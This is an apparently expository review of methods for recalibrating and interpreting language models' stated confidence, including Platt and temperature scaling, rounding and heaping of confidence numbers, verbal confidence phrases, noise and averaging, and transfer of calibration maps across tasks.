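Let g be a strictly increasing map, meaning that a higher s always gives a higher g(s). For any right answer with stated confidence s₁ and any wrong answer with stated confidence s₂, g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂, and g(s₁) = g(s₂) exactly when s₁ = s₂. AUROC depends only on how many of these pairs have higher confidence for the right answer and how many have equal confidence for both, so applying g doesn't change it.

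The same reasoning applies to a user who keeps only the most confident answers. The answers with s ≥ t are exactly those with g(s) ≥ g(t), so the user can still keep any set they could have kept before the correction, with the same accuracy. In the invented data, keeping answers stated at 90% or above retains 800 answers, of which 595 (74%) are right. After Platt scaling, a cutoff of 67% keeps the same 800 answers.

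Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing. Platt scaling is too if β is positive, which it was in all 22 of Shen's fits. Isotonic regression can create ties by merging neighbouring values. In Shen's data it reduced the average number of different confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases it left only one. Merging the 60% and 80% groups in the invented data would lower AUROC only from 0.665 to 0.661, but a user could no longer reject the worst 50 answers without also rejecting the next 150.

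A strictly increasing map does make a cutoff meaningful. Suppose a user wants to accept only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right. Applied to the raw numbers, that rule accepts 950 of the 1,000 answers, including 150 that are right only half the time. After Platt scaling, it accepts only the 500 answers stated at 95%, of which 80% are right.

### Small models and the limits of recalibration

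Shen tested how well these corrections work on eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both question sets, but accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to their stated confidence, which barely changed with model size.

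Platt scaling reduced the ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations, to between 0.015 and 0.116. The exception, Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, had started at 0.023. But AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.66, as the proof implies. For example, Gemma 3 1B's ECE on ARC fell from 0.687 to 0.030, but its AUROC was 0.516. Despite the low ECE, the corrected confidences gave little information beyond the fact that the model gets about a quarter of the questions right.

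Temperature scaling failed on the weakest models because it cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it. Dividing a positive log-odds by any temperature T leaves it positive. Shen proves that this limits how far ECE can fall when a model always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time. ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it must exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy. In eight combinations the best T reached 100, the highest value Shen allowed. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, which puts the lower limit at 0.276, and temperature scaling left its ECE at 0.283. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060.

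Shen then asked whether the corrected confidence could support a guarantee that the model's error rate would be at most 20% on the questions it answered alone. The model would answer when its corrected confidence was above a cutoff and hand the question to a person when it was below. An observed error rate under 20% could be luck. Shen therefore counted the errors among the calibration answers above each possible cutoff and calculated the highest true error rate consistent with that count at 95% confidence, with an allowance for having tried many cutoffs.

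Only three of the 22 combinations passed:

| Model and questions | Answers the model could give alone | Error rate on the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On ARC the two models passed mostly because they answered nearly everything correctly, so filtering by confidence made little difference. Only the TruthfulQA result depends heavily on separating correct answers from wrong ones. With a 10% error limit nothing passed, partly because 200 calibration questions are too few. Even with a single cutoff fixed in advance, a model answering all 200 could make at most 12 errors, or 6%, and still pass. No amount of data could certify the invented model at 20%, because even its most confident answers are wrong 20% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that future questions come from the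 same source as the calibration questions.

### Forecasts of events

When a model forecasts an event, its probabilities can fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the correction may have to push them towards the ends of that range. *AIA Forecaster* gives examples of the hedging that makes this necessary. OpenAI's o3 forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It put the record's chance of surviving any given week above 99%, then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. It also cut its forecast from 62% to 60% on whether an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. Both events happened. Two cases can't establish a general bias, but the comparison of corrections on 498 questions provides broader evidence. Without a correction, the Brier score was 0.1140.

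| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same question set | Fitted on a different set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Averaging log-odds, then stretching | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line in probabilities | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The scores in the middle column come from leaving out each question in turn when fitting. The version in the first column multiplies the log-odds by √3, about 1.73, and adds no shift. It turns 60% into 67%, 85% into 95% and 40% into 33%. This is temperature scaling with T = 0.58, which forecasting researchers call extremizing. It needs no labelled questions, and it beat every map fitted on the other question set. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Part of the gain may have another source, because 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, which includes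 a supervising agent that resolves disagreements between forecasts. That agent alone lowered the score to 0.1125.

The same report contains evidence that human forecasters also hedge. The median forecasts of a group of human experts improved most when stretched by a factor of 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AI system. The averaging effect mentioned earlier may contribute in both cases, since the AI system combined ten forecasts.

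Dai and colleagues found the opposite error in single forecasts. When they asked models about events on the prediction platforms Metaculus and Polymarket, the stated probabilities were too extreme, so stretching them would have made them worse. For Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 and the ECE from 0.104 to 0.034. Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling for a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That system had the market price on many questions, which may have left little to correct.

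A third pattern appears in biology. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, for instance that a drug raises the activity of a particular gene in a particular cell line. The test had 6,000 cases from three fields, and half the hypotheses were true. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

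| Model | Brier score, as stated | After Platt scaling | AUROC, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, answering at once | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |

Before correction, all four scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, although they ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Cross-fitted Platt scaling cut their Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102 and changed no AUROC by more than 0.003. The probabilities had been too low overall, so the correction needed the shift that Platt scaling adds to the log-odds. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 alone would have moved a forecast of 30% further in the wrong direction, to 19%.

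The low probabilities may partly reflect a reasonable assumption that most such hypotheses are false, but Igoe and colleagues had artificially balanced the test so that about half were true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration somewhat but made the ranking worse. A shift learned on balanced data would be too large where true hypotheses are rarer. Igoe and colleagues also note that the correction needs representative past outcomes, which don't exist for a new kind of experiment. Training Qwen3 on the task helped more than correcting its output. The best trained version scored 0.177 before recalibration and 0.171 after it, mainly because its AUROC was 0.820.

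### Maps that also use the question

The ranking proof applies only to maps that use nothing but the stated number. A map can add features of the question or the answer:

log-odds(probability of being right) = α + β × log-odds(s) + γ × feature

Two answers stated at 95% confidence can now receive different corrections. In the earlier example, where history answers at 95% were right more often than law answers at 95%, including the topic raises AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69. *Pinocchio* uses the length of the response along with the stated confidence. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes clustering similar examples and fitting a separate Platt map to each cluster.

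Each fitted number adds about 0.2/n to the expected Brier score, where n is the number of labelled questions. With 1,000 labelled questions, fitting two parameters for each of 50 clusters would add 0.02, while the split into history and law lowered the score by only 0.005. The increase is larger if a researcher tries many features and keeps those that look useful, since some will be false positives.

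Shrinkage reduces the noise in estimates for small groups by pulling each group's estimate towards the estimate for all groups. Murphy fits one slope and intercept for all question sources, then adds an offset for each source and penalises large offsets. When Tiwari and colleagues combine language models' forecasts with those of markets and crowds, they give the estimate from a group with n past questions a weight of n/(n + 50) and the overall estimate the rest. If the same rule were applied to success rates, a topic with 10 questions, all answered correctly, would have its own rate weighted by a sixth. With an overall rate of 80%, the estimate for that topic would be 83% rather than 100%.

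Dai and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to take a question and another model's forecast and return a corrected probability. The training data included 7,824 past questions, their outcomes and the forecasts people had made. The correction raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742, while Platt scaling left it at 0.723. The small model also generalized better to Kalshi, a platform absent from its training data, where Platt scaling and isotonic regression made the ECE worse.

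Some of that improvement comes from the small model's own knowledge. When Dai and colleagues withheld the other model's forecast, the small model still reached an AUROC of 0.650 from the question alone, almost equal to the 0.655 of Llama-3.3-70B's stated forecasts. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants better probabilities, but it means that a higher AUROC from such a map doesn't show that the original model knew more than it had stated. Measuring that requires comparing the map with one trained on the question alone.

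## Dealing with rounded, worded and noisy answers

A recalibration map can undo a smooth distortion, but it can't undo rounding, which gives many different beliefs the same number, or noise, which makes the number for a single belief vary from one answer to the next. If we know how a model rounds, though, we can work out the range of beliefs a number stands for, and averaging repeated answers can remove part of the noise.

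### How few numbers models use

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions from MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Of the 101 possible numbers, the models used between 15 and 28, and three numbers made up most of each model's answers.

| Model | Commonest number | Share of answers | Right at that number | Share of the top three numbers | Different numbers used |
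|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

Survey researchers call this piling up of answers heaping, and it limits what we can learn from the numbers. Gemini's stated confidence was 100 for more than two-thirds of its answers, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong.

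The study's figures for how well confidence separates right from wrong answers can't all be correct. On each question set, the answers Gemini gave with a confidence of 100 were right only 1 to 5 percentage points more often than its answers overall. With so many answers tied at 100, its AUROC could not have been above about 0.65 on any set, but the reported average is 0.79. The counts of which numbers the models used don't depend on these figures.

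Dai and Wang then tried scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20 and 0–50 on the same six models and on the older Llama 3 8B. All seven did best on 0–20 and worst on 0–5. The gain from using 0–20 instead of 0–100 ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 (0.92 to 0.95) to 0.08 for Llama 3 8B (0.71 to 0.79). It was the same size at higher sampling temperatures and when the prompt asked the model to act as a calibrated forecaster.

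These figures are ratios of meta-d′ to d′, a measure that Cacioli considers undefined for questions like these. ECE also improved on the 0–20 scale, for example from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini, but a recalibration map can lower ECE without changing the scale. The 0–20 scale is still easy to try, and its AUROC can be compared with that of 0–100 on the same labelled questions.

The models' answers stayed clustered near the top of the scale even when the prompt raised the bottom, defining 60 as no confidence and 100 as certainty. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers covered only 3.1% of the available range, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

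### Replacing a number with an interval

Economists have studied rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that asks people over 50 for the percent chance of events such as living to 75. Most answers are multiples of 5. An answer of 60% might mean 55–65% from one person and 59.5–60.5% from another, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, infer each person's rounding habit from all the answers that person gave:

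1. Collect the person's answers to every probability question in the survey.
2. Find the finest rounding they reveal. Someone whose answers are all multiples of 10, with at least one other than 0, 50 or 100, rounds to the nearest 10. An answer of 35 would show rounding to the nearest 5.
3. Replace each answer with an interval of that width. An answer of 60 becomes 55–65 for a person who rounds to tens and 57.5–62.5 for one who rounds to fives.
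4. Treat every value in the interval as possible in later calculations.

In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) pooled seven waves of the survey, which gave them about 107 answers per person. They found that about half the respondents rounded more finely near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. They therefore infer one rounding habit for the tails (below 25 and above 75) and another for the centre, separately for questions about health, personal finances and the economy.

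Suppose a person answers four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. Under the older method, the 5 and the 85 imply rounding to fives everywhere, so 30 becomes 27.5–32.5. Under the newer method, the answers imply rounding to fives in the tails and to tens in the centre, so 30 becomes 25–35 and 85 becomes 82.5–87.5.

Giustinelli and colleagues also require at least two answers that are fine enough before they classify a person as rounding finely, because an interval that is too narrow may leave out the person's real belief, while one that is too wide only makes the results less precise. The published version, *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, reports that answers from a further wave in 2016 support the method.

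A researcher can learn a language model's habit more easily, because the model can answer thousands of questions. The table shows what three models' numbers would mean if each model rounded to the nearest number it uses. The third model is the invented one, which uses only 60, 80, 90 and 95.

| Stated confidence | Uses every multiple of 5 | Uses only 80, 90, 95 and 100 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
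| 95 | 92.5–97.5 | 92.5–97.5 | 92.5–100 |
| 90 | 87.5–92.5 | 85–92.5 | 85–92.5 |
| 80 | 77.5–82.5 | 0–85 | 70–85 |

For the first two models, 95 means the same thing because its neighbours are 90 and 100 in both cases, but their other numbers differ. When the second model states 80, its unrounded confidence could be anything up to 85%, because it uses no lower number. Applying the survey rule would give a range of 77.5–82.5 instead, because the 95s suggest rounding to fives. For a model with such gaps, it is safer to put each boundary halfway between neighbouring numbers that the model uses.

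These intervals describe the model's confidence before rounding, which may still be inflated. The Platt line fitted to the invented data turns 92.5% into 72% and 97.5% into 88%. If a model with the same inflation used every multiple of 5, the answers it gave at 95% could have anywhere from a 72% to an 88% chance of being right. These figures are approximate because the line was fitted to rounded numbers. A user who sees only "95" should still use the average for the group.

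Rounding to fives raises the Brier score only slightly, and much less than putting most answers on one number does. If the true chances were spread evenly between 72% and 88%, knowing each one exactly would lower the group's score by 0.16²/12, or about 0.002. For a model that stated 100 for everything with a true chance between 60% and 100%, the same calculation gives 0.4²/12, or about 0.013.

### When a number means "I don't know"

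People sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* (Kleinjans and van Soest, 2010) separates this use of 50 from ordinary rounding. In its statistical model, a person first chooses to decline the question, say 50 to express complete uncertainty, or report a real probability. If they report a real probability, they then round it to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

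People who round to the nearest 50 turn low beliefs into 0 and high beliefs into 100, so too many 50s compared with 0s and 100s suggest that some of the 50s mean "don't know". Kleinjans and van Soest found that rounding could explain almost all the 50s in three of the four questions they studied, but not in the question about the chance that a health problem would limit the person's work within ten years. In the figures of Giustinelli and colleagues, 31% of the answers to that question were 50 and only 15% were 0 or 100. For the chance of leaving an inheritance of at least $10,000, where rounding could explain almost all the 50s, 8% of the answers were 50 and 52% were 0 or 100.

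Language models may also have a default answer, but probably near the top of the scale. Dai and Wang suggest that each model's most common number is such a default. Suppose that 200 of the invented model's 500 answers at 95% were defaults, given regardless of the question, and were right 68.5% of the time, like its answers overall. About 137 of the group's 400 right answers would then be defaults, leaving 263 among the other 300, or 88%. Recalibration gives 80% to the whole group, although the correct figure is 88% for the real reports and 68.5% for the defaults. Asking again on a different scale might separate the two, which could be tested on labelled questions.

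### Why a model may not round like a person

The interval method assumes that the respondent has a belief and reports the nearest round number. Manski and Molinari suggest that people do this to keep communication simple or to show that their belief is vague. Dai and Wang propose that a model's heaping may instead reflect how often particular numbers appear in its training text.

Their tests with unusual scales fit this idea. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of each model's answers were multiples of 5, although only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are. Between 9% and 21% of the answers fell clearly outside the permitted range. Dai and Wang also looked at the probabilities that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B gave to each possible number. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of 5 received 92–94% of the probability among the most likely candidates, and these probabilities closely tracked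 how often the models stated round numbers. But this is little evidence about the cause, because a model chooses its number from those same probabilities. The training text is also full of percentages that people rounded, so a model could have learned the habit by imitating them.

Whether these intervals are right depends on why the model rounds. If a model outputs 95 simply because it is a common number, it may do so even when its belief is closer to 85%, and the interval 92.5–97.5 would then be wrong. Rounding may also be less stable in models than in people. About 80% of survey respondents stayed in the same category of rounding or moved to a neighbouring one from one wave to the next. A model's rounding can change when the prompt names a different range, so a researcher has to infer it again for each prompt.

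### Turning phrases into numbers

Phrases such as "fairly sure" are harder to use because they have no position on a scale. Economists face the same problem with surveys that ask only whether prices will rise, fall or stay the same. *Application of the Free Tangent Law in Quantification of Household Satisfaction* explains that such answers don't directly measure how much inflation people expect, so researchers need a way to convert them into numbers.

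In 1975, the economists John Carlson and Michael Parkin proposed a well-known method for estimating expected inflation from worded survey answers. They assumed that people's expectations follow a bell curve, and that people answer "no change" if they expect inflation to be within some small distance δ of zero. Suppose 50% say prices will rise and 16% say they will fall. Half the curve then lies above δ, so the average expectation is δ. In a bell curve, 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the mean, so −δ is one standard deviation below δ, and the standard deviation is 2δ. The shares give the average and standard deviation only as multiples of δ. Carlson and Parkin set δ so that expected inflation equalled actual inflation on average.

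The same steps work for confidence. Suppose a model says "almost certain" for 50% of its answers, "fairly sure" for 30% and "not sure" for 20%. Assume its confidence follows a bell curve in log-odds, and that it switches phrases at 60% and 90% confidence.

- Half the answers are above 90%, so the mean is the log-odds of 90%, or 2.20.
- One-fifth are below 60%, whose log-odds are 0.41. In a bell curve, the lowest fifth ends 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the standard deviation is (2.20 − 0.41)/0.84, or about 2.13.
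- The middle "fairly sure" answer is at the 35th percentile, 0.385 standard deviations below the mean. Its log-odds are 1.38, which is a confidence of about 80%.

If the model switched phrases at 70% and 95% instead, the same shares would put "fairly sure" at about 88%. We can't tell from the shares which thresholds are right. Carlson and Parkin's solution would work poorly here, because setting the thresholds so that average confidence equals accuracy assumes that the model isn't overconfident.

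A researcher can instead put the thresholds in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* does this with ten phrases, including "Likely" for 60–70% and "Almost certain" for 90–100%, and asks the model to reply with only a phrase. This makes each phrase's intended meaning clear, but the model may not apply the thresholds accurately.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses language models as readers to estimate the confidence a statement conveys, then represents each phrase as a distribution of probabilities instead of a single one. It applies Platt scaling to the mean of the distribution and leaves the level of agreement among readers unchanged. Another model then rewrites the answer with a phrase that matches the corrected distribution.

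### Whether phrases keep their meaning

For questions with known answers, the value of each phrase can be calculated as the share of answers using it that are right, without assuming thresholds. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) calculated these shares for seven models on seven question sets. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times on a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions and was right 20 times, or 65%.

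The values worked well on new questions from the same set, with an average ECE of 0.08. On other sets the average ECE was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 for numerical confidence taken at face value. Recalibrated numbers would have been a fairer comparison for the first result, since only the phrases had been calibrated on labelled questions.

A phrase's value tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on the question set, with an average correlation of 0.76. The phrases mostly didn't keep their order from one question set to another, which makes this shift harder to correct. The average rank correlation between their values on different sets was only 0.21, and the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37.

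Small samples explain some of this instability. With 20 right answers out of 31, the true rate for "fairly certain" could plausibly be from 47% to 79%, and the main analysis included phrases that a model used only ten times. But when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases used at least 100 times, the average rank correlation was still 0.21. Models with higher accuracy were more consistent, so newer models may do better. Until someone tests them, a user should estimate the value of each phrase separately for each type of question.

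### How noise flattens a slope

A model can also give different confidence numbers for the same answer when asked in different words. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept DeepSeek Flash's and Claude Sonnet 5's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and reworded the request for confidence. One version asked for the chance that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. Stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of answers. Ghosh and colleagues also found that stated confidence depends on the format of the request.

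*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect of noise with coins. A forecaster has to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. If the forecaster learns the result of the first toss, the right forecast is 50% after heads and 0% after tails. If the forecaster also hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the second one, the forecast is 100% when both reported tosses are heads and 0% otherwise. This forecast still averages 25%, the true rate, so it isn't biased. It also contains the same information about the first toss, but it now varies with the unrelated toss as well.

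When this noisy forecaster says 100%, the true chance of two heads is 50%, because only the first toss is known. When the forecaster says 0%, the true chance is one in six. A difference of 100 points between forecasts therefore corresponds to a difference of only 33 points in outcomes, and a line fitted to outcomes against forecasts has a slope of one-third. In general, if the noise is unrelated to both the signal and the outcome,

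fitted slope = true slope × variance of signal / (variance of signal + variance of noise)

Here the signal has a variance of 0.0625 and the noise 0.125, so the signal again makes up one-third of the total variance. The coin example also shows how much of the loss each remedy can recover.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 25% | 0.1875 |
| First toss known, no noise | 0.125 |
| Noisy forecast, as stated | 0.25 |
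| Noisy forecast, recalibrated | 0.167 |
| Average of many noisy forecasts, each with a new unrelated toss | 0.125 |

Recalibration makes the noisy forecast better than the constant one but can't remove the noise. Averaging removes it completely in this example. After a first toss of heads, half the forecasts are 100% and half are 0%, so their average approaches the correct 50%.

Noise also flattens a logistic slope. A model with a true slope of 1 would show a slope of about 0.89, like the invented model's, if its reports contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.24 in log-odds, or about two percentage points at a confidence of 90%. The invented model may therefore not vary its confidence too much, even though its slope is below 1. The flatter slope is still the right one for correcting a single noisy report. An average of five reports contains less noise and needs a steeper slope, so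 a researcher who wants to correct such averages has to fit the map to averages of five as well.

### Asking more than once

Averaging reduces only errors that differ from one request to the next. Suppose the choice of wording adds a variance of 0.2 to a model's reports in log-odds, and random sampling adds another 0.2. Averaging ten samples with the same wording would leave a variance of 0.2 + 0.2/10, or 0.22. Averaging two samples with each of five wordings, also ten requests, would leave 0.2/5 + 0.2/10, or 0.06. At a sampling temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same number each time for a given wording, but the error due to wording remains.

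Averaging repeated samples can also undo some rounding. If a model whose belief is 93% outputs 95 in 60% of samples and 90 in the rest, the average is 93. This works only if the mix of numbers changes with the belief, so more samples add no information when a model outputs 95 every time.

A confidence score can be steady without being informative. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measure robustness by how little a confidence score varies across wordings of the same answer. Most of the methods they tested were robust, but their scores also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. In a simulation, a score that depended only on the question's difficulty, and so was the same for every answer to that question, still reached an AUROC of 0.83. Averaging would make such a score steadier but no more sensitive to the answer.

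Adding a different signal to the average doesn't always help either. Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with how often three more samples gave the same answer. AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude. With only eight or nine wrong answers per model, neither change was distinguishable from chance.

### Separating bias, information and noise

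Satopää and colleagues turned the coin example into a statistical method for real forecasts, called the BIN model after bias, information and noise. It imagines that all the evidence about an event adds up to a number Z, which follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and that the event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster sees only an imperfect reading of Z, called R:

- bias = average of R − average of Z
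- information = covariance of R and Z
- noise = variance of R − information

Information is 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing relevant and 1 for one who knows everything. The forecaster converts R into a probability as if R contained no bias or noise. A forecaster aware of the noise would first move R towards its average, multiplying the distance between them by information / (information + noise). The same factor flattens a fitted slope.

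The BIN model has to assume that forecasters don't correct for noise, because someone who did so perfectly would produce the same pattern of forecasts as someone with less information and no noise. A researcher should therefore apply the BIN model to a language model's raw numbers, since recalibrating them first can make noise look like missing information.

Satopää and colleagues applied the method to a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence community, with thousands of participants between 2011 and 2015. Training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. Each did so mainly by reducing noise, even though the training had aimed to reduce biases.

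*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* applies the same method to language models, using five forecasts for each of its 965 test questions. Two versions of the same model, one trained on the Brier score and the other on a logarithmic score, had almost equal Brier scores (0.1648 and 0.1653). The Brier-trained version had improved mainly by gaining information, with little reduction in noise, while the log-trained version was less noisy. The difference persisted when the researchers repeated both kinds of training. They suggest that a noisier forecaster may be preferable when a user can average several forecasts, and a less noisy one when the user has to act on a single forecast.

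Averaging may remove less noise than the BIN estimate implies, because that estimate includes any variation unrelated to the outcome, even mistakes that recur in every sample. If a language model always becomes more confident when a question mentions a famous person, and this is unrelated to whether its answer is right, asking ten times and averaging won't remove the error. The spread of its reports on the same question, across samples and wordings, shows how much noise averaging can remove.

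## Correcting confidence where the right answers are unknown

Every correction so far has needed labelled questions, but the most important cases often have none. A law firm may ask a model about contracts that no lawyer has read yet, and a company may ask it about next year's sales. Methods for such cases replace the missing answers with an assumption. They take the correction from another task, from events with known probabilities, from the model's confidence in rival answers, or from what several forecasters expect of one another.

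### Borrowing a map from another task

A researcher can fit a recalibration map on a task where the right answers are known and apply it to a task where they are unknown. This assumes that answers with the same stated confidence are right equally often on both tasks.

Shen tested a version of this with cutoffs for how confident a model must be to answer without human help. Shen chose each cutoff using the science questions in ARC, to keep the error rate at or below 20%, then applied it to TruthfulQA. With unscaled confidence, all five models had error rates above 20% on TruthfulQA.

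| Model | Answered alone | Error rate | Answered alone, rescaled | Error rate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

For the last two columns, Shen first applied temperature scaling to each task separately, which already requires labelled TruthfulQA questions. Even so, only Gemma 3 12B came much closer to the limit. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so no rescaling could help.

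The best temperature can vary widely between tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.97 on ARC, which leaves a stated confidence of 95% almost unchanged, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which lowers it to 58%.

A change in difficulty is enough to make a map from stated confidence to accuracy wrong when it is borrowed from other questions. Suppose the invented model moves to harder questions and gets 40% of them right instead of 68.5%. Within its right answers, and within its wrong ones, each confidence value still appears in the same proportion as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of being right at every stated value then fall to 0.307 times their previous level, which is (0.4/0.6) / (0.685/0.315).

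| Stated confidence | Right on the original questions | Right on the harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 65% | 36% |
| 80% | 50% | 23% |
| 60% | 30% | 12% |

The log-odds in every row fall by 1.18, so a Platt line would keep its slope but need a lower intercept. A user with the old map would still read 95% as 80%. The ECE on the harder questions would be 0.26, better than the 0.48 of the raw numbers but still poor. A map fitted on the harder questions would overcorrect on the original ones, raising their ECE from 0.21 to 0.26.

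Ma and colleagues found the same asymmetry in confidence derived from token probabilities. Maps fitted on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, but maps fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. *Shared Doubt* (2026), which transferred confidence estimates from one language to another, also suggests that difficulty affects transfer. Calibration carried over best when the model's accuracy was similar in the two languages.

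*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* is more encouraging. It took corrections for worded confidence learned on one dataset and applied them to another, using MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages. On one of its measures, the average error fell in all six transfers. But error is easy to reduce when the raw numbers are far off, and it can remain large, as the fall from 0.48 to 0.26 shows.

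The assumption behind the difficulty calculation also lets a user update a map without labels. On the original questions, the invented model stated 95% for 58% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. On the harder questions, where 40% of its answers are right, it would state 95% for 0.4 × 58% + 0.6 × 32%, or 42%, of all its answers. A user who observed that share could solve for the accuracy and lower the intercept to match. With 1,000 answers on each task, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Marking 100 of the new answers by hand would give a margin of about 10 points. The calculation fails completely for a model that states the same numbers whether it is right or wrong, as several of Shen's small models nearly did.

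Importance weighting, another adjustment, gives labelled questions more weight the more they resemble the new ones. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that the calibration still uses only the old task and ignores the model's confidence on the new one, even though computing that confidence requires no labels.

Another way to correct a tuned model's confidence is to use its base version, on the assumption that the model was well calibrated before tuning made it worse. *BaseCal* (2026) does this by mapping the tuned model's internal activity back to that of the base model. It had the best calibration of the label-free methods in 29 of 30 comparisons. On TriviaQA and MMLU it was about as good as temperature scaling fitted on labelled questions, but it was worse elsewhere. The method needs access to the model's internals, and a poorly calibrated base model would give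 a poor correction.

A researcher can't tell when a borrowed map fails on a task without labels, so it is worth testing the transfer on labelled tasks first. With several such tasks, the researcher can fit the map on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each task. If the error varies widely from task to task, it will probably be just as unpredictable on the unlabelled task.

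### Learning the report function from known chances

Economists can correct a person's stated probability for an unchecked fact by comparing it with the same person's reports of known chances, a method from Sonnemans and Offerman. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) developed this into a general correction, using reports for known chances from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. One example given to participants was the statement that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. If a person states 70% both for the snow and for a known chance of 80%, the person's corrected probability for the snow is 80%.

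*Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) addressed a gap in this method. The payment for a stated probability r is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't, so anyone who states 50% gets 0.75 either way. People who give extra weight to the worse outcome may therefore state 50% for a whole range of beliefs. In one calculated example, every chance from 43% to 57% leads to a report of 50%, so the exact belief can't be recovered from that report.

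Their remedy adds a fixed bonus of 1 if the event happens. The bonus doesn't change which report has the highest average payment, but a report of 50% now pays 1.75 if the event happens and 0.75 if it doesn't, instead of a sure amount. In theory, the flat stretch disappears and each report corresponds to one belief.

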